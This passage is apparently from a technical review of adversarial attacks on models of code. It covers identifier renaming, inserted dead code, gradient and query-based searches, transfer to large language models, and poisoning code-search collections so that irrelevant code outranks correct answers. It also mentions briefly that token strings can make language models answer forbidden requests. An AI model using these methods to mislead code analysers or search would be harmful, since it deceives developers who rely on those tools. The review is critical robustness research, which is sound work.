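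Strings in malware files are closer to source code. For classifiers of those strings, *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* (2021) found that single-step FGSM often succeeded but changed the strings too much. Iterative PGD gave the best results when the limit on changes applied to each number separately. When the limit applied to the overall distance, PGD stayed close to the original strings but had a low success rate.

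Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) have since tested both FGSM and PGD on LSTMs and GRUs, but their models classify network traffic, so the attacks did not need to produce a real identifier.

*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) attacks models that identify who wrote a program. Instead of gradients, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of edits and spends more time on the promising ones. On code by 204 programmers, the attack reduced the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%.

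## Do more gradient steps fool models of code more often?

Published experiments on models of code often vary the number of gradient steps together with the number of names tried or places edited, so when an attack with more steps succeeds more often, the extra steps may not be the reason.

### One renamed variable at three depths

Yefet and colleagues used DAMP on three models, with a different maximum depth for each, and let it rename one variable per program. For comparison, they gave an attack with random names the same number of tries. The last two columns show the share of correct predictions that stayed correct:

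| Model | Gradient steps in a row | Random names | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Up to 2 | 34.1% | 6.0% |
| GGNN | Up to 3 | 96.24% | 57.99% |
| GNN-FiLM | Up to 10 | 95.56% | 83.55% |

The deepest attack was the least successful, but depth can't have caused this. DAMP stops as soon as a name fools the model, so a deeper search of the same width on the same model finds everything a shallower one finds, and sometimes more.

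Other differences between the models probably explain the pattern. Code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, and any wrong one counts as a success for the attack. GGNN and GNN-FiLM fill a gap in the code with one of two to five variables, and DAMP has to change that choice by renaming an unrelated variable. The graph networks also have 6 and 10 layers, while code2vec is much shallower. Random names alone changed 66% of code2vec's answers but less than 5% of the other models', so code2vec was easier to fool even without gradients.

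The random control doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. Isolating it for code2vec would require the single-gradient attack described earlier, which tests the top six names, but the table doesn't include that attack.

One hint that more steps help comes from Yefet and colleagues, who say that DAMP needed ten steps on GNN-FiLM to come close to its success on the other models. This implies that shorter searches fooled GNN-FiLM less often, but they give no success rate for a shorter search with this remark. Even with ten steps, DAMP fooled GNN-FiLM on only 16% of programs, compared with 42% for GGNN, so the two rates were not very close.

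The kind of edit made a clear difference at a fixed depth. With the same search on code2vec, adding an unused variable left 21.83% of predictions correct, while renaming an existing one left 6.0%. Yefet and colleagues suggest this is because an unused variable affects a smaller part of the model's calculation.

### When counting words works better

In the targeted attacks on code2vec, DAMP had a stronger rival that uses no gradients. For a target label $y_{bad}$, it gives each variable name $v$ the score

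$$\frac{\#(y_{bad}, v)}{\#(v)}$$

The attack scores each name $v$ by dividing the number of times $v$ appears in training methods with that label by the total number of times $v$ appears. It then tries the names with the highest scores. The attack needs the training data but not the model's weights.

Of ten target labels, the word count beat DAMP on four when both attacks renamed a variable:

| Target label | Success of the word count | Success of DAMP |
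|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| `run` | 59.1% | 48.5% |
| `value` | 28.2% | 23.3% |
| `size` | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| Average of the other six | 13.6% | 33.7% |

Yefet and colleagues call the differences on these targets usually small, which is fair except for `run`, where the word count succeeded on 10.6% more of the programs. For at least that share, a working name existed that DAMP's search missed. This is evidence that the gradient at the current name can be a poor guide to names elsewhere in the vocabulary, and that a longer or wider search could have found more working names.

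Averaged over all ten targets, the gradient attack still did better, succeeding about 39% of the time against 28% for the word count. When any wrong prediction counted as a success, the word count did worse than choosing names at random and left 53.53% of predictions correct.

### More places to edit are not more steps

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared attacks that make one edit with attacks that make five. Their attack sets both depth and width to one, so making five edits creates more holes to fill but still uses only one gradient step to fill them. The comparison therefore doesn't test one step against many.

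These are F1 scores for a recurrent network that predicts function names and was not trained to resist attacks. CodeSearchNet and Py150 are public collections of code.

| Dataset | Unedited | One edit, random name | One edit, gradient | Five edits, random names | Five edits, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, small set | 37.8 | 29.5 | 23.3 | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| Java, CodeSearchNet | 32.3 | 23.5 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 9.8 |
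| Python, CodeSearchNet | 28.9 | 21.7 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| Python, Py150 | 34.3 | 29.3 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 16.5 |

Going from one gradient-guided edit to five lowered F1 by a further 5.5 to 11.8 points. Five edits with random names also did more damage than one gradient-guided edit on three of the four datasets. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran the same tests on code2seq, a model that uses paths through the syntax tree, and there the single gradient-guided edit did more damage on three of the four datasets. Each attack did more damage in four of the eight comparisons, so editing four extra sites helped about as much as using the gradient.

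In the "random" columns, only the names are chosen at random. The one-edit attack still tries each of eight kinds of edit and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This explains how one edit with a random name could lower the first score in the table by 8.3 points, when no single kind of edit with a random name lowered the same network's score by more than 4.0.

There are too many sequences of five edits to try them all, so the attack samples ten per program and keeps the one that harms the model most. Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked whether ten was enough, using a network they had trained to resist attacks. Its F1 on unedited Java programs was 37.8. Sampling ten sequences lowered it to 29.7, twenty to 28.5 and fifty to 27.4. The first ten sequences reduced F1 by 8.1 points, and the next forty by another 2.3.

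### What happens when the number of steps changes

Srikant and colleagues did vary the number of gradient iterations, on the same type of recurrent network. Their results cover five attacks. The earlier attack is that of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, with random places to edit. The others are the joint and alternating methods described earlier, with and without smoothing. The figures are the share of correct output words that the attack made wrong:

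| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Joint | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
| Alternating | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Joint, smoothed | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| Alternating, smoothed | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

Srikant and colleagues designed this comparison to test the choice of where to edit, not the number of steps. Both attacks use the same algorithm to find the new name at a given site, so the rise from 19.87% to 23.16% comes from choosing a better site. The baseline may also be weaker than the original attack, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept the most damaging of eight kinds of edit, while this version picks a site at random.

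Extra sites again had a large effect. On Python, the earlier attack gained 17.6 points when it could edit five sites instead of one, while switching to the best new attack at one site gained 10.4. The best new attack at five sites beat the earlier attack at one site by nearly 32 points, but the earlier attack could make up more than half of that gap just by editing five sites.

The study's headline 52% improvement is the relative increase from 19.87% to 30.25%, the largest of the four possible comparisons. The same calculation gives 38% for Python at five sites, and 27% and 22% for Java. Without smoothing, the new attacks gained only 0.25 points on Java at five sites, which is too small a difference to mean anything on about 2,300 programs.

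In a version of the experiment without inserted print statements, which change a program's output, the smoothed alternating attack succeeded 26.46% of the time at one site and 51.24% at five sites. The earlier attack succeeded 16.39% of the time at one site and 35.14% at five. The strongest attack therefore doesn't depend on inserting print statements, an edit many people would reject, although its success rate at one site is somewhat lower without them.

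The most direct evidence about repetition is a plot of success against the number of iterations, at five sites:

- the earlier attack did not improve with more iterations;
- alternating optimisation levelled off after about three;
- joint optimisation needed nearly ten, and ended lower.

Counting both updates in each alternating iteration, the comparison is about six against ten.

The flat line for the earlier attack comes closest here to testing the effect of the number of gradient steps alone. The attack had already chosen its sites and used further steps only to choose names for them, which didn't help. Srikant and colleagues call this consistent with a finding by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, but that study varied the number of edit sequences and kept the number of gradient steps at one, so the only evidence for the result is this one plot.

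There are at least two possible explanations. A site chosen at random may have little influence on the prediction, and then no name will work there, however many gradients the attack computes. The attack may also switch back and forth between the same few names, as DAMP did between `i` and `count` in the earlier example when `len` wasn't available. Attacks that also choose the site get better results, which fits the first explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

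DAMP's second step may still help because it gives DAMP another name to test, even if that name is no better on average.

### Why a rough loss surface misleads the gradient

Smoothing helped more than extra iterations did. Srikant and colleagues introduced it after plotting the loss around a sample program and finding it jagged, with sudden rises and falls over short distances. They replaced the loss $J$ with an average over nearby points:

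$$J_{smooth}(z, u) = \mathbb{E}\left[ J(z + \mu\xi,\ u + \mu\tau) \right]$$

Here $z$ holds the switches that select places to edit, and $u$ holds the weights on the replacement names. The random shifts $\xi$ and $\tau$ have length at most 1, and $\mu = 0.01$ makes them small. Srikant and colleagues found that shifting $u$ gave most of the benefit, so they left $z$ unshifted to save time.

A loss with one variable shows why this can help. Suppose

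$$L(w) = w + 0.01\sin(1000w)$$

The loss rises steadily with $w$, apart from a ripple that never changes it by more than 0.01. But the ripple makes the slope $1 + 10\cos(1000w)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. An attacker who computes one gradient would therefore go the wrong way almost half the time.

The average slope over all points within 0.01 of $w$ is between 0.46 and 1.54, which always has the right sign. The attack averages over only ten random points, so its estimate is noisier and has the right sign about two times in three. This is modestly better than a single gradient, but the improvement accumulates over several steps.

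In the earlier `__call__` example, the attack without smoothing picked the right parameter, `a`, but renamed it to `copies`, which didn't change the prediction. It found the successful name, `datetime`, only with smoothing.

The smoothed alternating attack computes up to ten gradients per update, or up to 60 in three rounds. The unsmoothed attack probably could not have done as well with the same number, since it had levelled off after three rounds. Computing ten gradients around the same point seems to have helped more than using the same number in further rounds. Srikant and colleagues recommend one to three smoothed rounds for generating attacks during training.

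But the benefit varied a lot. On Python at one site, smoothing added 7.1 points to the alternating attack and only 0.6 to the joint one, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Smoothing can remove small variations in the loss, but it gives no information about how the loss curves between two names, because renaming a variable moves a weight from 0 to 1, a hundred times further than the largest shift.

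### Can an attack do better without gradients?

*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021) reported an attack on code2seq that computes no gradients and often lowered the model's performance more than a gradient-based attack did. O'Reilly also worked on the study with Srikant.

Springer and colleagues started with the length of each token's embedding, measured by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Rare tokens had short embeddings and common tokens had long ones, except that the most common tokens also had short ones. They suggest that a token has to be common enough for the model to learn something from it, but not so common that it appears everywhere.

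Code2seq represents an identifier by adding up the embeddings of its first five tokens, so a token with a long embedding moves the sum further. The attack takes three steps:

1. Pick a local variable at random.
2. Pick a token at random from those with the longest embeddings.
3. Rename the variable to that token repeated five times.

Using the same token five times makes the identifier's embedding five times as large in magnitude, whereas the embeddings of five different tokens would partly cancel out. An attacker who can't see the embeddings can choose from the most common tokens instead.

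Springer and colleagues compared this with the published figures of Ramakrishnan and colleagues for code2seq, trained on the same small set of Java programs:

| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, rename a variable | 0.414 | 0.389 | 6% |
| Gradient, add a try/catch block | 0.414 | 0.336 | 19% |
| Gradient, add a print statement | 0.414 | 0.312 | 25% |
| Gradient, worst of all the edits | 0.414 | 0.246 | 41% |
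| STRATA, long embeddings | 0.425 | 0.316 | 26% |
| STRATA, common tokens | 0.425 | 0.328 | 23% |

STRATA, which uses a list of common words, did about four times as much damage as gradient-based renaming. On a 24-core machine without a graphics processor, it produced 20,000 attacked programs in seconds, after a few minutes of preparation, while the gradient attack took hours. It's therefore reasonable to ask whether computing even one gradient is worthwhile, let alone several.

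The two attacks didn't follow the same rules, though. The gradient attack fills its hole with one token, while STRATA's names have five. Springer and colleagues tested one-token names too, on the methods that have a local variable to rename:

| New name | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original name | 0.369 |
| One random token | 0.381 |
| One token with a long embedding | 0.362 |
| One random token, five times | 0.310 |
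| One token with a long embedding, five times | 0.214 |

With a single token, STRATA lowered F1 by 2%, while the gradient attack lowered it by 6%. This result is more convincing because the gradient attack was at a disadvantage: it had to work with every method, including those with no variable to rename. STRATA's large effect requires both a long embedding and repetition. On a version of code2seq trained on 16 million methods, a random token repeated five times changed 77.3% of predictions, compared with 86.3% for a token with a long embedding.

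The gradient attack in the comparison also takes only one step and tries only one name, so STRATA's result is a good argument against that attack but not against iterative ones. A fairer comparison would use an attack that chooses five tokens in turn and recomputes the gradient after each.

Even "gradient-free" needs some qualification, because Springer and colleagues ran the model on attacked test programs and chose the token list size that gave the lowest F1. For the small Java set, that size was 1,000 of about 72,000 tokens.

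Against a bidirectional LSTM, names with long embedding vectors did no better than random ones, although the embeddings showed the same relationship between length and token frequency. An attacker therefore can't count on this shortcut against a recurrent model. Springer and colleagues think it may work on code2seq because that model adds up token embeddings, but they say they haven't fully explained the difference.

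### Aiming at a chosen answer

The usual reply to STRATA, which is partly right, is that long embeddings don't indicate which wrong answer the model will give, whereas a gradient does because the attacker can compute it for the loss of a chosen label.

Springer and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, in which they renamed a variable to a particular word repeated five times to get that word into the predicted name. When they chose target words with long embeddings, which already have a strong effect on the model, the attack succeeded 37.1% to 58.7% of the time, depending on code2seq's training data. With targets drawn from all tokens, success fell to between 1.4% and 3.9%.

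These rates are about as high as DAMP's average of 39%, but for an easier task. Springer and colleagues count an attack as successful if the chosen word appears anywhere in the output, so `sortMission` would count for the target `mission`. A DAMP attack succeeds only if the model outputs the whole target label.

Yefet and colleagues tested a similar idea on code2vec under the stricter rule. Their control first renamed a variable to the target label, then tried names with nearby embeddings. It succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 28% for the word count and 39% for DAMP. It didn't repeat the name, and doing so wouldn't help against a model that looks up the whole identifier in its vocabulary.

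The gap was wider on the graph networks. DAMP made GGNN choose a particular wrong variable 31% of the time, compared with 2% for random changes to the characters of a name. For GNN-FiLM, the rates were 12% and 4%. No simple rule connects the name of an unrelated variable to the answer in these models, and the gradient is much more useful.

### Repeated queries in place of repeated gradients

Much of the recent work uses iterative attacks without gradients, because attackers often can't see a model's weights. An attacker can still rename a variable, submit the program, check whether the model has become less confident in the right answer, and use the result to choose the next name. Each step takes at least one query, and many take hundreds, because the attacker has to test the candidates that a gradient would have ranked.

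These attacks differ mainly in how they choose candidates. CODA, the attack in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), borrows names from other programs and compares embeddings to find similar ones. It continues until the model makes a mistake or the pairs of names run out. RNNS uses the results of earlier attacks to decide where to look for new names. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested it on 18 models in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*.

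The number of queries soon became a separate problem. Zhang, Ma and their co-authors list the heavy computation needed to check candidates among the weaknesses of earlier methods. *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) also cites the high number of model calls as one reason existing attacks fall short in practice. It proposes using attention, the weights that a model puts on different parts of its input, to reduce the number of calls.

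Huang, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, argue that most attacks waste the information from failed attempts and so get stuck at local optima. To learn more from each query, their attack, ITGen, represents each edited version of a program as a string of bits and searches these versions with Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tests the version with the most promising prediction. The process resembles recomputing a gradient, since each result changes the direction of the search, but it uses only queries.

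Over nine models, Huang and colleagues report success rates 47.98% higher than those of ALERT, the attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, and 69.70% higher than those of another attack called BeamAttack. These are relative gains. In September 2026, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* compared the same attacks on clone detection with its own attack, STRIKE, and found smaller ones:

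| Attack | Average success on three models |
|---|---|
| STRIKE | 35.50% |
| CODA | 24.55% |
| ITGen | 20.65% |
| ALERT | 17.85% |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% |

ITGen's advantage here is 16% over ALERT and 46% over BeamAttack. The new test covers one task and the original covered several, so the results don't contradict each other, but the original averages may not predict performance on a new target. ITGen also needed fewer queries than STRIKE, ALERT or BeamAttack. STRIKE's lead doesn't show that each step of its search is better, because it may restructure the code as well as rename identifiers, whereas ITGen only renames them.

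STRIKE's cost depends heavily on the task. Against CodeBERT, these were the averages per attacked program:

| Task | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Code summarisation | 155 | 89.98% |
| Clone detection | 906 | 41.98% |
| Vulnerability detection | 1,505 | 98.88% |

The vulnerability test covered 1,742 functions, so the whole attack took about 2.6 million queries. DAMP's search on code2vec needs at most seven forward passes and three backward passes per program. The models, tasks and permitted edits differ, so this comparison doesn't measure how much computation the gradient saves, but an attacker who has the weights has little reason to start with an attack that takes a thousand queries.

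More search had diminishing returns for STRIKE too. On clone detection, raising the number of candidates and the patience of the search above their defaults increased success only slightly, while the number of queries grew two to four times in some cases. Improving the candidates may help more than searching longer. On CodeGPT, an older language model for code, replacing the model that proposes STRIKE's structural edits with the newer GPT-5-nano cut the queries for vulnerability detection from 1,409 to 332, but success also fell from 98.82% to 91.54%. On CodeBERT, the same replacement hardly changed the number of queries.

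STRIKE's search can get stuck in local optima, as a gradient attack can. When no new name helps, STRIKE makes the change that hurts the attack least and continues, but it stops after two such changes in a row. These changes can help it escape a local optimum, as MHM can by occasionally accepting a worse name.

STRIKE's black-box access also has to include more than the model's final answer. For its two classification tasks, STRIKE uses the probability of the correct label to tell whether a change helped, and for summaries it compares the output with a reference summary. The evaluation presents this as a way to test robustness offline, where the tester has the right answers. An outsider attacking a service that returns only "vulnerable" or "safe" couldn't tell whether a change helped until the label flipped.

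## Do the attacks carry over to models they were not built on?

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can avoid sending it hundreds of queries by using a surrogate, a similar model whose weights are available. The attacker edits the program until the surrogate makes a mistake, then gives the result to the target. In the strict form that *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes, the attacker sends the target no queries while building the attack. Yefet and colleagues note that an attacker can also make a surrogate by querying the target and training a copy on its answers, then compute gradients on the copy.

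An attack carries over only if the same edited program fools both models. Researchers also call an edit "transferable" if it works in many programs. For example, Yefet and colleagues added the unused variable `int introsorter = 0;` to several methods, and each time code2vec predicted the name `sort` with 100% probability. Before the edit, it had predicted `reverseArray` for one method and `indexOf` for another. Introsort is a sorting algorithm, so the variable's name is clearly related to the predicted label. Apart from a few such cases, their edits did not work in other programs.

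*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) describes its attack as transferable because the method works on several tasks and programming languages. The attack searches for new edits against each model, so its success doesn't show that a program edited to fool one model would also fool another.

### Counting the programs that transfer

Suppose again that an attack edits 900 programs that model A labels correctly, and that A mislabels 450 of them after the edits. Model B labels 800 of the 900 originals correctly, including 400 of those 450. After the edits, B mislabels 100 of those 400.

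| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 100 / 400 | 25% |
| Share of all attacked programs that B had right | 100 / 800 | 12.5% |
| B's errors on everything that fools A | 150 / 450 | 33% |
| Random renaming of the same 400 programs | 60 / 400 | 15% |
| Transfer rate minus the random result | 25% − 15% | 10 points |

The 25% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can choose among many programs and submits only those that fool A. An attacker who needs to get one particular program past B has a chance closer to 12.5%, assuming that failed attacks on A never fool B. If 20 of those failed attacks did fool B, the chance would be 15%. The 33% figure also counts 50 programs that B got wrong before any edits.

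The random control matters as much here as it does for direct attacks. If random names fool B on 60 of the 400 programs, only 10 of the 25 points are due to the attack. A stricter control would use random names that also fool A. If those fooled B on 90 programs, the gradient would account for only 2.5 of those 10 points, and the other 7.5 would come from testing names on a similar model.

Comparing attacks with different numbers of gradient steps is harder still. Suppose the first gradient step fools A on 250 of the 400 programs, and 75 of these also fool B, a transfer rate of 30%. Later steps fool A on the other 150, of which 25 also fool B. The overall transfer rate drops to 25%, even though the extra steps increased the number of programs that fool B from 75 to 100.

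### Why one step transferred better on images

Early work on images found that, for a fixed limit $\epsilon$, iterative attacks cause more errors than single-step attacks but transfer at lower rates. *Mitigating Deep Learning Vulnerabilities from Adversarial Examples Attack in the Cybersecurity Domain* (2019) credits this result to Kurakin and colleagues.

Dong and colleagues built attacks on Inception v3 with one to ten iterations of I-FGSM, keeping $\epsilon$ at 16, and tested the images on three other networks. The success rate on those networks gradually fell as the number of iterations rose. These rates cover all the attacked images, so the fall was not caused by a change in which images were counted.

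The usual explanation is overfitting. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), a single step underfits the source model because its straight-line approximation of the loss is inaccurate. An iterative attack follows the source model's gradient so closely that it ends at a local maximum specific to that model's weights.

The earlier two-number example shows how this can happen. Model A's loss is $a + 0.5b - b^2$, and its label flips when the loss exceeds 1. Suppose model B's loss is $0.8a + 0.5b$, with the same threshold:

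| Attack built on A | End point | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| I-FGSM | (1, 0.25) | 1.0625 | 0.925 |

FGSM fails on A but fools B, while I-FGSM does the opposite. I-FGSM kept $b$ low because of a curve in A's loss that B's loss doesn't have. An attacker who first checked the results on A would also have discarded the FGSM result, even though it fools B.

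In a later experiment by Dong and colleagues, the attack with momentum kept a high success rate on the other networks as the number of iterations grew. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* applies random transformations to the image during the attack, so that the perturbation depends less on exact details of the source model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes attacking several models at once, on the reasoning that a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

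The best step size also depends on the target model. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) compared ten step sizes for an iterative attack built on Inception v3. Large steps worked better on ordinary networks and small steps on networks with defences.

By 2026, researchers treated iteration as the normal way to build a transfer attack. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) defines the standard attack as a series of projected gradient steps, as in PGD. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes both FGSM and PGD as prone to overfitting the surrogate. The early finding therefore applies to plain I-FGSM and doesn't mean that iterative attacks transfer poorly in general.

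### Should the same be true of names?

The number of gradient steps in an attack can affect transfer only by changing which name the attack chooses. If a single-step attack and a ten-step attack both rename `i` to `len` in the same program, they produce identical programs, which will fool the same models.

On images, extra steps let the attack reach combinations of pixel changes that one step can't produce. A DAMP attack can reach any name in the vocabulary with its first step, but a single-step attack can still overfit to the surrogate. Taking the highest score among 5,000 names favours names with unusual embeddings in the surrogate, which may be accidents of its training.

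Names also differ from pixels because each model has its own table of embeddings. Two image classifiers with the same input format receive the same numbers, so a point such as (1, 0.25) represents the same input in both. If `len` has the embedding (1, 0.25) in model A, it may have a different one in model B, and B may split a longer name that A keeps whole. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a name that works only because of its embedding in A to work on B.

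A name can also work because programmers use it in another kind of code. Models trained on similar code should learn similar associations, so such a name should transfer better. `introsorter` looks like this kind of name, while `scsqbhj` doesn't. The overfitting explanation therefore seems plausible for names, but transfer may depend on whether the name is meaningful or accidental, rather than on whether the attack takes one step or many.

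When the attack stops also matters. DAMP stops at the first name that fools the surrogate, even if only narrowly. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) explains that the authorship attack of Quiring and colleagues instead keeps searching for a fixed number of iterations, collects several successful programs, and sends the target the one with the highest loss on the surrogate. This assumes that more search helps transfer, but the image results for plain I-FGSM would suggest the opposite.

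### Early tests on code disagreed

Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their adversarial programs transferred between models trained on the same data, for example from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, but they give no transfer rates. Random changes to a name's characters also fooled GGNN occasionally, so a transfer rate of a few per cent would have been weak evidence of transfer. DAMP's low success rate on GNN-FiLM also left relatively few programs to test. They fixed the maximum number of steps for each model, so the result doesn't show whether a shorter or longer search would have produced programs that transferred better.

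*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) reports much more transfer. It used an attack called ACCENT to build adversarial programs on each of five models that write comments for code, including an LSTM, a transformer and a graph network, and tested those programs on the other four. For every model except Rencos, it reports that comment quality dropped by 50% on Java and 37% on Python. Comments can get worse in many ways, while GGNN only chooses among a few variables, so an edit had fewer ways to succeed against it.

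*Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) used a white-box attack on a small sequence model of the type that Srikant and colleagues had attacked. It found that a "significant proportion" of the edited programs also misled large language models asked to summarise the code, so a surrogate doesn't have to match the target in size.

The surrogate model, on which the attack is built, may need to have something in common with the target. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* describes SCAD, a transfer attack on authorship models, which requires the surrogate and the target to extract similar features from the code. Discrete inputs do not in themselves prevent transfer, since attacks also transfer between models of ordinary text. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) covers attacks on text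 classifiers and strings of tokens that make one language model answer forbidden requests and also work on closed models.

### What HABITAT's 64% counts

Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, report success rates of up to 64% against large code models, using adversarial programs built by attacking smaller ones. Their attack, HABITAT, inserts code or comments that should not change what the program does. It chooses among six types of insertion, including a block under `if False:`, a loop that never runs and a function that nothing calls. To find good combinations, it uses a bandit algorithm, which repeats choices that have worked well while still trying others. The algorithm rewards an insertion both for moving the smaller model's representation of the program and for changing the label that model predicts.

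HABITAT uses no gradients, so it has no gradient steps to vary. Li and Tang varied the number of places to edit from 1 to 15, but report those results only for the smaller models.

For the transfer test, they built attacks on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, then gave each original program and its edited version to three larger models. These are the ranges over the three surrogates:

| Target | Authorship programs | Defect-detection programs |
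|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 17% to 42% | 56% to 65% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 7% to 16% | 16% to 26% |
| StarCoder | 7% to 10% | 3% to 9% |

CodeLlama made an error on 64% of the programs that HABITAT built on UniXcoder, but StarCoder made an error on only 3% of them. The headline 64% therefore describes one especially weak target.

The larger models also had a different task. The smaller ones identified a program's author or looked for defects, but Li and Tang asked the larger ones whether the original and edited programs did the same thing, ignoring comments and code that never runs. An error on that question doesn't mean CodeLlama would miss a defect. Li and Tang report no results for unedited pairs or random insertions, so CodeLlama may just be bad at comparing programs. The F1 scores are consistent with a test in which every pair was equivalent. If so, StarCoder could have scored well by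 answering "equivalent" almost every time.

The 64% doesn't seem to be a transfer rate in the usual sense either. The exact figure, 64.56%, matches 102 of 158 programs. HABITAT's success rates on UniXcoder fit the same total, and its usual rate of about 20% would mean that it fooled UniXcoder on 31 to 34 programs. The test therefore seems to include every program HABITAT edited, and most of CodeLlama's 102 errors were probably on programs that never fooled UniXcoder. UniXcoder was also a poor surrogate, with only 44.14% accuracy on unedited programs in a task with two possible answers.

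On the smaller models, random insertions succeeded about half as often as the bandit search on defect detection (11.5% versus 23.6% on average) and about two-thirds as often on authorship (16.9% versus 25.9%). The larger models had no random control, which would have been easy to add and would have made the transfer result much more informative.

Li and Tang found that most pairs of the smaller models were sensitive in almost unrelated places, with correlations below 0.1, but all three models were vulnerable to unreachable blocks and loops that never run. The type of edit may therefore transfer better than its exact location.

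### Transfer between code search models

*Vulnerable Code Search* provides the most detailed evidence on whether gradient-guided renaming transfers to other models. The attack renames identifiers in irrelevant code so that a search model scores it as more similar to a chosen query and ranks it higher.

The surrogates were CodeT5+, with 110 million parameters, and OASIS, with 1.5 billion. The targets included Nomic-embed-code, with 7 billion, and the closed model Voyage-code-3. The table shows the average rise in similarity over 10,000 pairs of queries and Python snippets, on the same scale of 100 as before:

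| Model that ranks the code | Attack built on CodeT5+ | Attack built on OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.9 | 23.2 |
| OASIS | 18.2 | 13.7 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.3 | 28.4 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 27.1 | 19.0 |

The attack built on CodeT5+ was stronger on every model, including OASIS itself, so using the target's own gradients doesn't always produce the strongest attack. OASIS generally showed smaller gains, which *Vulnerable Code Search* links to its training and its crowded embedding space, but that doesn't explain why its own gradients produced the weaker attack.

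Of the snippets that gained similarity on the surrogate, at least 98% also gained on the target. This isn't comparable with the 25% transfer rate in the earlier example, because any increase counts, however small. A more practical question is whether the irrelevant code overtakes the right answer. Adding the average gain from the CodeT5+ attack to the usual similarity of irrelevant code gives a rough estimate:

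| Model | Irrelevant code | After the attack | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 20.6 | 59.5 | 54.2 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 2.0 | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| OASIS | 47.1 | 65.3 | 68.5 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 37.8 | 65.0 | 71.4 |

On the surrogate, the average attacked snippet scores higher than the average correct one. On the other three models it scores slightly lower, so the attacker's chances depend on how many snippets they can insert. When the attack changed 10% of a 500-snippet collection separately for each query, the share of queries for which Voyage-code-3 ranked the right answer first fell from 79.4% to 4.4%. When it changed 1%, or five snippets per query, the share fell by 58.8 percentage points.

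The effect was much smaller when 20 queries shared one collection, with one attacked snippet targeting each query. Mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the right answer's position, fell by 38.2 points out of 100 on CodeT5+ but by only 11.9 on OASIS and 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code. The test was small, but it is probably closer to what an attacker could do to a real collection of code.

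### Meaningful names transferred better

Removing either the gradient or the reward for query-like words shows which part of the attack transfers:

| Attack built on CodeT5+ | Gain on CodeT5+ | Gain on Nomic-embed-code |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| Without the gradient | 30.9 | 35.4 |
| Without the reward for query-like words | 30.9 | 22.7 |

The two reduced attacks are equally strong on the surrogate, but the one that relies on query-like words is almost 13 points stronger on Nomic-embed-code. This fits the idea that names with a widely shared meaning transfer better than names that suit one model's embeddings. The gradient still adds 3.9 points on Nomic-embed-code, compared with 8 on the surrogate.

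A similar pattern appeared with large language models. In that test, a model had to pick the function that matched a description, and the attacker changed two of the wrong candidates. These are averages over five programming languages:

| Attack built on CodeT5+ | GPT-5.4-mini accuracy | Gemini-3.1-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Full attack | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Without the gradient | 83.8% | 84.0% |
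| Without the reward for query-like words | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Without the rules on naming style | 90.4% | 91.4% |

The attack lowered accuracy by about 17 points, and by about 11 without the gradient. The naming-style rules mattered most, though they had made almost no difference to the search models. *Vulnerable Code Search* suggests that incoherent names are less effective against a language model. The test has no control with random names, but the version without the gradient serves a similar purpose and shows that most of the damage doesn't depend on gradients.

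DAMP also transferred in this setting. When the researchers adapted it to code search and ran it on OASIS, it raised similarity by 10.5 points on that model and by 10.8 to 16.2 points on the other three. This shows that DAMP's choice of names isn't always specific to one model. It doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because the task and the measure are different, and raising similarity is much easier than changing a label.

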